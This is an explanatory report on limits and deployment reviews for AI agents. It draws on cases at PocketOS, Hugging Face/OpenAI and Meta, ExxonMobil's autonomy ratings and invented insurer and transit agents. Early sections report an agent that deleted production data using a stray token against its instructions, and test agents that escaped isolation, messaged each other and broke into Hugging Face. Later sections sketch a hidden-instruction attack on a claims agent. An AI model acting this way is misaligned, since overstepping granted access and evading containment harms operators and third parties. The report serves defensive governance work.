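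Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it did so using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reported that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. He said Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's system required no confirmation before deleting them. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

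Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on most of the facts but presents them differently. Abdelwahab explains that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. He also says Railway keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered all the customer's data. *Empty Pockets*, a Daily WTF column about software blunders, blames Railway for issuing such a powerful token and PocketOS for leaving it in a file.

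The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands on the code's history unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything it has done. But the episode does show that an agent can use any credential in any file it can open, even one that nobody meant it to have.

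Of the possible limits, a delay before deletion would most clearly have prevented the loss. Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect at once. Crane has said that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to cancel. Railway has since added a delay for deletions made through the programming interface.

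The other possible limits are less certain to have worked. Railway's narrower tokens work in fewer places, but a token for managing the live service's domains might still have covered the live database. Crane complained that Railway didn't make users type "DELETE" to confirm, but a confirmation step limits an agent only if the agent can't complete it, and an agent can type "DELETE" too.

A review would have rated the task itself low-risk because it concerned a test environment. An organisation following the six cyber security agencies' guidance might have allowed it. It's also not clear that the task would have broken Meta's Rule of Two, since none of these accounts mentions untrusted input.

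### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It published the disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July.

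OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour over six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents "meant to be isolated from one another" exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The researchers didn't assess OpenAI's fixes, so the description of the fixes below is based on the company's own account.

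OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's accompanying technical report show what the design relied on.

| What the design relied on | What went wrong | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| An internal service would supply software packages, so agents wouldn't need the internet | The service had internet access itself, and contained flaws nobody knew about | Removed the service from this environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections |
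| Agents on separate tasks couldn't communicate | They all used the same package service | Began building more strongly isolated test environments |
| Isolation would be enough without the safeguards used in products | Nothing monitored the models' written reasoning during these tests | Required such monitoring for tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff would recognise a serious warning | They investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue | Told staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

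OpenAI had "tested and validated" the isolation. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, the company also closed the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. The earlier validation and the repairs dealt with known weaknesses, so they could not show that no others remained.

People also had chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but those who led the response in July didn't recognize the messages' significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the June alert. An alarm doesn't speed up the response if the supervisor misjudges it.

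OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. A better test would be an incident the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software and had switched off some safeguards to measure what they could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. In later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A refund agent has an easier job and no instruction to look for security flaws, so the shop shouldn't expect 700 copies of it to attack a supplier. But the PocketOS agent looked for a way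 round an obstacle during routine work, so the shop should still avoid a design that is safe only if its agent never does.

### Data exposed by following advice

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent a routine question and followed the steps it proposed. The steps made a large volume of company and user data visible to employees who shouldn't have had access, though no one had broken in (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*). The exposure lasted about two hours and triggered a "Sev-1" alert. Meta said the data didn't leave the company.

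The accounts differ on how much the agent did itself. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, states that the agent acted without approval, but an AI system wrote that summary. According to Knowles, the engineer made the change.

If Knowles is right, the agent needed no access beyond what it normally used to answer questions. Taking away its tools would have made no difference, because the permissions that exposed the data belonged to the engineer. A limit on the change itself would have helped, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens user data to more staff. An organisation that classes an advisory agent as harmless because it can't act should check what the people it advises can do.

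### A limit that worked

During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login. They gained full control inside that customer's container, a sealed-off part of Modal's computers, but didn't get any further into Modal. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

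Modal had designed its system on the assumption that a customer's container might contain hostile code, so the customer's mistake didn't affect the rest of Modal's system. This isolation didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents used the container to send requests to other companies. An agent that is isolated from other containers may still be able to reach the internet.

This comes from a single statement by OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect and doesn't describe how hard the agents tried to get out of the container. It is still the clearest example in these reports of a limit that held against agents that had already got past other limits.

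### What the surveys count

The most quoted figure on how common such failures are comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which reported that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. It surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

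Neither the announcement nor the summary page for the full report, Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), defines "incident", so the word could cover anything from a deleted database to an agent opening the wrong folder. The announcement lists data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%) among the consequences, and adds that no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. This is surprising because minor incidents usually outnumber serious ones. Respondents may have counted only serious incidents, or the questionnaire may have encouraged them to report some kind of harm.

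Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* then made the finding sound more definite by describing "agent-related incidents" as cybersecurity incidents. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, published the same month and paid for by a different security company, Zenity, did ask about security incidents involving agents. It put the figure at 47% (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026).

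Even a well-defined figure of this kind would be a poor measure of a particular agent's risk, because an organisation with more agents has more chances of an incident. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of an incident in a year, an organisation with 10 agents has a 65% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the chance per agent is only 1%, an organisation with 105 agents also has a 65% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵). The survey result would be the same in both cases, although each agent in the first is ten times as risky.

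The survey is more useful on what organisations do when an agent exceeds its scope. 38% of respondents said the action needs a person's approval, 24% said it must be logged, and only 11% said the system blocks it automatically. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about, and an organisation can't set limits for an agent it doesn't know exists. These answers come from the same sponsored sample, but they suggest that many organisations haven't yet tried the strict limits that security engineers recommend.

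### Missing, wide and broken limits

The three main cases involve different combinations of failures. The entries for Meta are tentative because the public accounts don't describe its permissions in detail.

| Case | Never set | Set too widely | Set, but didn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A delay on deletions through Railway's programming interface | A token for web domains that covered the whole account | None known |
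| Hugging Face | Monitoring of the models' reasoning during these tests | One package service shared by agents that were meant to be separate | The tested barrier between the agents and the internet |
| Meta | Possibly a second check before opening data to more staff | Possibly the engineer's permissions | None known |

Limits were missing or too wide in all three cases, if the reading of the Meta case is right. Only the intrusion clearly involved a limit that failed after OpenAI had set and tested it. Three cases are too few to show how often such failures happen, and an organisation may never notice that a barrier has failed. Even so, it makes sense for the shop to look for forgotten tokens and missing delays before it pays for more elaborate isolation.

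The cases also show how two safeguards can fail together. Two limits that each fail once in 100 attempts will both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. At PocketOS, though, the database and its volume backups shared one volume, so a single command removed both. In OpenAI's tests, the package service that was meant to keep agents off the internet also connected agents that were meant to be apart. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, because "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

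When an agent works near sensitive data, how much it can access matters most. The token at PocketOS gave access to everything in the account. If the agent had copied customers' bookings to an outside website instead of deleting them, neither a 48-hour delay nor a backup would have helped. At Meta, closing the access after two hours prevented further viewing but couldn't undo what employees had already seen. An organisation therefore has to keep the data, and any credential that opens it, out of the agent's reach from the start.

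An agent near a critical system needs limits that make its actions recoverable. Delays and backups work well, provided the agent's credentials don't let it remove them. Recovery also has to be fast enough. PocketOS got its data back, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. That would be a disaster for a hospital whose patient records can be unavailable for at most an hour, even if it lost no data.

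### Whether these are ordinary faults

Many security engineers see nothing new in missing limits and overly powerful tokens. A careless contractor with PocketOS's token could have deleted the same volume. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a security training organisation's commentary on the Hugging Face intrusion, argues for the old remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials, isolation and monitoring. On this view, what is new is the speed and autonomy of the actor.

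This is right about most of what happened at PocketOS. Railway closed the gap within days by extending a delay it already had, which required no advance in AI. Critics of agents also can't cite the case as proof that technical limits don't work, because the relevant limits weren't there.

But a fault that is easy to fix may still be common, and an agent can make an old fault more dangerous. A token forgotten in a file does no harm while nobody uses it. Most employees who found that a credential didn't match would ask a colleague instead of searching other files for a more powerful one. Abdelwahab adds that an agent may not recognize that a business depends on a storage volume, and tends to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. His company has a reason to stress the agent's part in the loss, but the PocketOS agent did behave that way.

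The argument is weakest for limits that break. OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about, and agents were back on the internet within days. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, developers also have to train models to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI is now doing this but has not yet shown how well it works. The shop has more immediate protection because its agent doesn't need to run code or install software. An agent that can only call a refund service and an order database has far fewer places to look for a flaw.

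### Counting deployments as well as incidents

The number of incidents alone can't show how well technical limits work, because it also depends on how many AI systems are in use. The consultancy BCG (2025) cited a 21% rise in incidents reported to the AI Incidents Database from 2024 to 2025 as a reason for urgent action. If the number of systems in use doubled in that time, reported incidents per system fell by about 40%.

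A better record would count the agents in use and note which limits each one had. Suppose deletions were delayed for 100,000 agents and immediate for 5,000, and insurers learned of 40 permanent data losses in the first group and 10 in the second. The loss rates would be 0.04% and 0.2%, so agents without the delay would have lost data five times as often, although the number of losses alone would make the delay look harmful. Organisations that use delays may also be more careful in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

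Incident reports would have to state whether the limit was missing, too wide or broken. They should also include attempts that a limit blocked, because those show that the limit was needed and worked. METR has asked AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs and investigations would help explain why limits break, but measuring how often they break would also require companies to publish how many agents they ran and under what restrictions.

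Cloud providers could begin with data they already have. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers cancel in that time. To count how many of those came from agents, it would have to distinguish agents from other software. It couldn't do that in April, because the agent used the same kind of token as an ordinary script.

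## How a deployment review makes and justifies the choice

In a deployment review, an organisation approves an agent's autonomy pattern, records its reasons and sets the conditions for reviewing it again. Two such decisions are public, both at the oil company ExxonMobil, whose staff described them in a July 2026 paper.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates every agent separately on what it can do (capability, from C1 to C5) and what the company authorises it to do (allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5).

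| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people take every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Acts, but each action needs approval, must be reversible or must have another safeguard |
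| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within limits, without approval of single actions, even irreversible ones |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Makes decisions under a policy, with no routine human involvement |

Reviewers start with the capability level, which caps the allowed level, so a C4 system can have A4 at most. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they lower the allowed level and ask again. A system that is still too risky at A1 goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to end up between A1 and A3.

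The result depends heavily on the question about risk, which reviewers answer with questionnaires that ExxonMobil developed for earlier kinds of AI. Other organisations have to supply their own. Neither scale mentions data sensitivity, so it can affect the result only through the risk questionnaires.

A3 also covers both an agent that waits for approval of each action and one that acts alone but only in ways someone can reverse. An organisation that records only "A3" therefore hasn't recorded whether a person must approve each action before the agent takes it.

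Starting from the highest possible level also has a drawback, because whoever wants less autonomy has to argue for it. If reviewers are unsure whether A4 is safe, the project team can press them to leave the agent at A4. If reviewers started at A1 and required evidence for each step up, the team would have to justify the added autonomy. Zheng and colleagues partly correct for this by requiring stronger justification for A4 and A5.

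### Why one system acts and the other only advises

One of the two systems maintains a platform that collects live sensor data from drilling. When a user asks it to find and fix gaps in the data, it locates them, reads the job logs to find the cause, and runs a repair job. ExxonMobil rates each component agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents can plan and complete work from a goal. The system runs at A3. A supervisor monitors the results and approves consequential repairs, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data.

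The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads technical drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is rated C3 but runs at A2, so engineers make every consequential decision and take every action.

| | Data-repair system | Engineering adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | C4, runs at A3 | C3, runs at A2 |
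| Can anyone verify the output independently? | Yes, against reliable data | No |
| Can anyone reverse the action? | Yes | Mostly not: nobody can undo a wrong size once the equipment is down the well |

Both systems run one level below their cap, but only one may act, because they differ in verifiability and reversibility. Even if a better model raised the adviser to C4, engineers would still have no independent way to check its output, and the reasons for A2 would still hold.

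Someone has to find an error before they can reverse it, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a repair job can introduce errors silently. Repairs to the sensor data are reversible in practice because someone can compare the result with reliable data.

Their argument for the adviser relies too heavily on human review. They say a flawed recommendation does less harm than a flawed action because a reviewer can catch it, but an engineer may struggle to catch an error in something nobody can verify, and reviewers in experiments have missed many errors that were easier to check. ExxonMobil's engineers may do better than those reviewers, since they are experts and ordinary software checks the system's reasoning at each step.

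Zheng and colleagues write that the two deployments show that the framework is effective, but they give no figures for errors, incidents or time saved. They are also assessing their own company's framework, and they leave a proper evaluation to future work.

### A default for each combination of ratings

An organisation with dozens of agents may want a default design for each combination of data sensitivity and mission criticality. Reviewers can depart from a default if they record why. The defaults below combine the four views with the evidence on them, but nobody has tested them as a set. They assume that the organisation rated its data and functions before anyone proposed the agent, that the agent reads some untrusted input, and that human reviewers miss a substantial share of errors. They also assume that leaks are permanent but many operational mistakes are reversible.

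| Data sensitivity | Mission criticality | Default pattern | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The agent acts alone under spending and rate caps, and staff audit a sample | Approving each action would cost more than the mistakes | A new tool or data source, or so many cases that small losses add up |
| High | Low | The agent opens one record at a time and has one fixed outbound channel; a person approves anything sent elsewhere | Nobody can undo a leak, but the work can wait | A task that needs many records at once, which favours a fixed workflow |
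| Low | High | The agent alone takes a few reversible actions that staff have tested; a person approves the rest | Delay and wrong actions do the harm | Staff who can respond before serious harm occurs, which favours approval |
| High | High | The agent reads narrowly and prepares the work; a person or a fixed workflow acts | A leak and a wrong action would both be serious | An independent check on the output and a way to reverse the action, for one type of action at a time |

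In all four cases, a fixed workflow that does the job well enough should come first.

Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for US military software teams, bases its default level of autonomy only on the sensitivity of the data. It recommends that teams working above Impact Level 2, a low step on the Defense Department's scale of data sensitivity, start with AI that only gives advice or writes drafts for a person to apply. This default makes sense where a coding error could endanger a mission, but it does little to prevent a leak, as with the shop's drafting agent. The guidance separately addresses leaks by keeping AI output away from classified and other controlled data until teams have validated their safeguards for such data.

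*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) offers a different matrix with four cells, based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It crosses risk with ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the right answer. A decision with several reasonable answers is hard to check, so ambiguity measures something close to ExxonMobil's verifiability, which the table above includes only as a reason for change.

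However, their matrix does not include data sensitivity as a separate factor. One of their routine, low-risk examples is an agent at the telecoms company One NZ that turns marketers' requests into searches of the customer database. The low-risk label fits the marketing decision better than it fits the data. A badly chosen audience does little harm, but a search that returned customers' names and addresses to the wrong person could do real harm.

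### An agent that answers insurance claimants

Suppose a health insurer wants an agent to answer claimants' questions, such as why the insurer paid only £340 of a £600 physiotherapy bill. The agent would read claim files that contain medical records. A leak could do serious harm, but the insurer could manage for a day without the agent because claimants can phone.

The case is invented, but US agencies already use agents for comparable work. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses them in its virtual contact centre to help collect patients' information. The IRS, the US tax authority, uses agents to process requests. The vendor, Salesforce, says they won't pay out money or make final decisions, an assurance that is stronger if the agents' permissions block those actions.

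The reviewers first ask whether the work needs an agent. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams answer this in writing before they choose a design. A good candidate meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can set the steps in advance.
- The material is unstructured, such as letters and notes.
- The task involves other systems.
- Someone can check progress before harm occurs.
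- The team can limit the harm.
- The agent should beat the simpler alternative by a margin that the team fixes beforehand.

Some conditions rule out an agent no matter how many criteria it meets, for example if a fixed workflow already does the job or if nobody can verify the outcome.

The insurer receives 1,000 questions a day. About 600 ask only whether a claim has arrived or when the insurer will pay, and a fixed workflow can look that up. The other 400 need someone to read letters and policy wording, so they could justify an agent. Currently, 30% of these claimants phone again within a week. The insurer decides to withdraw the agent unless that rate falls to 24% over 2,000 questions.

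The number of cases matters as much as the size of the required improvement. In a hospital example, Arora and colleagues require an agent to reduce delays and medication errors by 20% over 90 patients. If errors normally affect 10% of patients, about nine of the 90 would be affected on average, and a 20% cut would spare fewer than two. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Arora and colleagues developed their criteria with two experienced practitioners and haven't tested them on real projects.

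### Reach and outbound channels

In the project team's first proposal, the agent can search all 200,000 claim files and send email. An attacker could upload a doctor's letter containing a hidden instruction to find a celebrity's records and email them to the attacker. Removing the agent's power to change records wouldn't prevent this, because the attack only requires reading files and sending email.

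The reviewers ask for a narrower design. When a claimant logs in to the insurer's website, an ordinary program gives the agent a token that opens only that claimant's file and expires when the session ends. The agent can reply only on the page where the claimant is logged in. It has no email, no web access and no memory between sessions. A hidden instruction may still mislead the agent, but it can now reveal only the records in that one file, and only to whoever is logged in as the claimant.

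The reviewers also have to look for ways data can leave that don't look like messages. If another company runs the model, the insurer sends that company medical records with every question. Logging the agent's steps creates more copies. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for reviewing deployments, lists both among the ways an agent can expose private data. The insurer therefore needs a contract that bars the model company from keeping the text, and it should remove medical details from the logs.

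With so few powers left, the system is close to a fixed workflow. It still counts as an agent because the model chooses which documents to open, in what order, and when to stop reading.

Limiting what the agent can reach doesn't prevent wrong answers. If it wrongly tells a claimant that an operation is covered, the claimant might go ahead and owe thousands of pounds. The reviewers therefore sort the agent's actions into three tiers that Arora and colleagues suggest. The agent may explain past decisions by itself. It may draft answers about future cover, but a clerk checks and sends them. It may never change a claim, make a payment or open anyone else's file, and its permissions enforce this.

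### The decision record

The insurer then records the decision.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain past claim decisions to claimants who have logged in |
| Ratings | Confidentiality high. Integrity moderate, because a wrong explanation could make someone miss an appeal deadline. Availability low, because the phone line can cover for a day. |
| Fixed workflow | Used for the 600 status questions a day. Rejected for the other 400, which involve letters and policy wording. |
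| Approval | Rejected for most replies. Checking 400 a day at two minutes each would take 13 hours 20 minutes, and clerks would see the reply but not everything the agent had read. Used for about 40 questions a day on future cover. |
| Limited reach | Chosen as the main safeguard, because a leak is permanent and the agent needs only one file at a time. |
| Supervision | Used to find wrong explanations. Clerks audit 30 random sessions a day, and an alarm sounds if the agent tries to open another file. |
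| Remaining risk | A relative may use the claimant's login. A file may contain another patient's letter. Some wrong explanations will go unnoticed. |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of claims service |
| Stop procedure | Any claims supervisor can revoke the agent's credentials. Claimants then see a phone number, and the status workflow keeps running. Staff test this every three months. |
| New review | Before any new model, tool, data source, outbound channel or type of question. Immediately after a disclosure to the wrong person. Otherwise after 12 months. |

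The design combines all four options, each for a different purpose. At four minutes per audited session, the audits and the remaining approvals take 3 hours 20 minutes a day, a quarter of the time full approval would take. The insurer doesn't rely on audits to prevent leaks. By the 3/*n* rule, even 3,000 audited sessions without a disclosure would be compatible with a disclosure rate of one in 1,000 sessions.

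The entry on remaining risk is more useful with numbers. If one file in 2,000 contains another patient's letter, an agent that opens 400 files a day will open such a file about every five days. Marsh can then decide whether to accept that risk or pay for a program that checks the name on each document first.

The stop procedure names the people who can use it so that staff don't have to find the owner before stopping the agent. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet similarly said that employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch".

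Cuneo and colleagues would add the insurer's legal duties and a list of controls that aren't ready. They grade each control as sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The insurer's token program might be sufficient for its human clerks but not yet demonstrated for an agent, because nobody has tried to make the agent open the wrong file.

A review can end with permission to build and test but not to launch. Cuneo and colleagues reach this decision for a fictional bank that wants an assistant to help customers pay bills. The bank's payment service already works, but the checks between it and the new assistant don't exist yet. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that their method leads to better decisions.

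### An agent that restarts timetable services

A city transport authority wants an agent to restart the programs behind its live timetable. The data are public, so a leak would do no harm. But when departure boards fail during rush hour, passengers start missing connections within minutes.

An ordinary program can already restart anything that crashes. The authority wants the agent for harder faults, such as when all 12 programs seem to be running but the boards show last night's times, and someone has to work out which program is stuck.

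Suppose there are 20 alarms a month, and 15 are real faults. If every restart needs approval, the on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to reach a computer, read the agent's diagnosis and approve, and the restart takes one more minute. She never makes a mistake, so she rejects all five false alarms. Passengers go without a working timetable for 240 minutes a month (15 × 16).

An agent that acts alone needs two minutes for its diagnosis and one for the restart. Suppose it fixes 12 of the faults (36 minutes) and restarts the wrong program in the other three, so the engineer has to step in (57 minutes). It also restarts a healthy program at each false alarm (5 minutes). The total disruption is 98 minutes. The approval gate causes more than twice as much, even though the engineer is always right.

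Some officials make the same argument. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, said that unless people are taken out of the loop, the human "will always be your limiting factor". The examples were low-risk tasks, such as asking trucking companies for documents. At the same event, Melody Bell of the Energy Department said her office would never take people out of the loop.

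The choice for the timetable depends on how fast people can respond. If an engineer in a control room could approve within a minute, each fault would last four minutes and the monthly total would fall to 60 minutes, so requiring approval would be better. The authority could require approval when the control room is staffed and let the agent act alone at other times.

Averages also don't show the worst case. If all 12 programs restarted at once, they might overload the database and take down the whole timetable. One such outage of two and a half hours would cancel the month's benefit. The reviewers therefore let the agent restart only one program at a time, and no more than three an hour in total. After that, it has to call the engineer. It can't install software, change settings or edit the timetable, because wrong times could strand more passengers than a blank screen.

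These limits also restrict the damage an attacker could do. Outsiders can get text into the logs that the agent reads, for instance by typing instructions into the search box of the authority's app. If the agent obeyed those instructions, the attacker could cause at most three needless restarts an hour.

The low data rating holds only if the agent's credentials, unlike the token at PocketOS, work nowhere else. If the transport authority's restart account also gave access to the ticketing system, the agent could reach passengers' payment details, and the reviewers would have to rate its data again.

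### "Can it? Should it? May it?"

MeriTalk reports that Jennifer Franks, acting chief technology officer at the US Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor of federal agencies), sums up a review in three questions. The first, "Can it?", is whether the organisation and its systems are ready. The second, "Should it?", is how much independence the consequences of the agent's actions justify. The third, "May it?", is whether the agent has the authority and security controls it needs to act.

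Franks's first question, "Can it?", is broader than ExxonMobil's capability rating. The claims agent might explain bills perfectly in tests and still fail this question because the insurer had misfiled letters. The three questions are easy to remember, but they don't help reviewers choose between approval and limited reach, because either can be the answer to "Should it?".

In FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, Gleb Tsipursky proposes answering "May it?" with a short authority statement for every agent that a federal agency buys. The statement would cover six points, and contracting officers and chief information officers would have to approve any increase in the agent's authority. The two invented agents' statements might look like this.

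| Point | Claims agent | Timetable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A token for one file, which expires with the session | An account that only the restart program accepts |
| Network reach | Claim files, the claimant's web page, the model company | Monitoring logs, the restart program, the model company |
| Right to run code | None | None |
| Data access | The logged-in claimant's file | Technical logs and public timetables |
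| Communication with outsiders | Replies to the claimant, and text sent to the model company | Text sent to the model company |
| Actions without approval | Explains past decisions | Restarts one listed program at a time, up to three an hour |

Tsipursky's article is an opinion piece, not government policy, and he earns his living helping organisations adopt AI. The statement is still useful because an engineer can check each line against the system's actual permissions. It covers powers but not the reasons for them, so it can't replace a decision record. Another opinion piece, FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, suggests two points the statement lacks: how long the authority should last and how quickly someone can revoke it.

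Tsipursky also sorts agents into three levels of authority. He would require independent evaluation before an agent can, for example, run code on live systems or communicate externally without review. The claims agent might fall under that rule because it writes to claimants. A buyer who fills in the six points first can see that it can't write to anyone else.

### Who should review

Cuneo and colleagues suggest that the project owner and the technical architect lead the review, with help from operations, security, privacy, risk and compliance staff. Sebastian and colleagues report that no agent at One NZ goes live without a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer held that role for an agent that reconciles accounts.

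A named owner has a reason to fix problems, but usually also wants the agent to launch. If Marsh has promised her directors that the claims agent will save money, she is badly placed to judge whether its remaining risk is acceptable. She could still own the agent, but the insurer could give the power to refuse the launch to someone who gains nothing from it, such as the head of privacy.

The seniority of approvers matters too. Code.mil's guidance warns against leaving approval to the nearest available technical reviewer, and says programmes should specify which approvals must come from government staff and which can come from contractors. The reviewers should also include people who do the work now. A claims clerk may know that many couples share one login, which an architect wouldn't learn from a diagram of the system.

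### How a review becomes a formality

A review can become a formality when reviewers have too much to read. Code.mil's guidance warns that if people can't keep pace with what AI systems produce, having a human in the loop amounts to "compliance theater". The warning is about reviewing agents' output, but a committee with 40 deployment requests on its agenda has the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests measuring how often reviewers approve without opening the available evidence. The insurer could easily do this by checking who opened the test results before voting.

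A review is a formality if the organisation has already made up its mind. A team that has spent a year on an agent will find reasons to launch it, so Arora and colleagues want the required margin in writing before anyone builds anything. Cuneo and colleagues say researchers who test their method should count a justified decision to narrow or reject an agent as a useful outcome. If a committee has never refused or narrowed a proposal, either every team submits good designs or the committee isn't influencing the designs.

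Even a careful review loses its value if the agent's permissions grow afterwards. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this "authority drift". A developer connects the agent to one more tool to solve an immediate problem, or gives it broad access because that is quicker to set up, and nobody checks its combined permissions. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a sales chat agent, coincidentally named Drift, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for the security company Netskope, which has a commercial interest in the problem he describes. An organisation can easily test for drift by comparing each agent's authority statement with its live permissions once a month.

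Review triggers are meant to catch such changes, but they can overload reviewers if they fire too often. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructs the history of Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Between 26 March and 31 August, its developers made 27 groups of code changes, but only three releases to the live system changed its behaviour. Reviewing every group of changes would have meant a review every six days, while reviewing only those releases would have meant one about every seven weeks.

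The insurer could therefore hold a full review when a release brings a new model, tool, data source or outbound channel, and repeat its standard tests for smaller changes. Wording changes shouldn't be exempt, since one of the three releases in Zara's history included a major rewrite of the agent's instructions. Cuneo and colleagues sensibly let staff restrict or suspend an agent at once to protect people, but require a new decision for any expansion.

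A vendor may replace the model without changing the product's name, and a trigger tied to the insurer's own releases would miss that. The insurer should ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model or for notice of any change.

The new review also needs suitable evidence, which the agent's old logs may not provide. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two new safety gates that would refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. Logs of 7,200 earlier runs weren't enough to decide whether to approve either gate, because the old system had never refused anything and so the logs didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues could decide on both gates after they restored saved copies of the system and reran only the runs that a gate would have interrupted. An organisation can do this only if it saved those copies, so it has to decide what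 to keep before it launches the agent.
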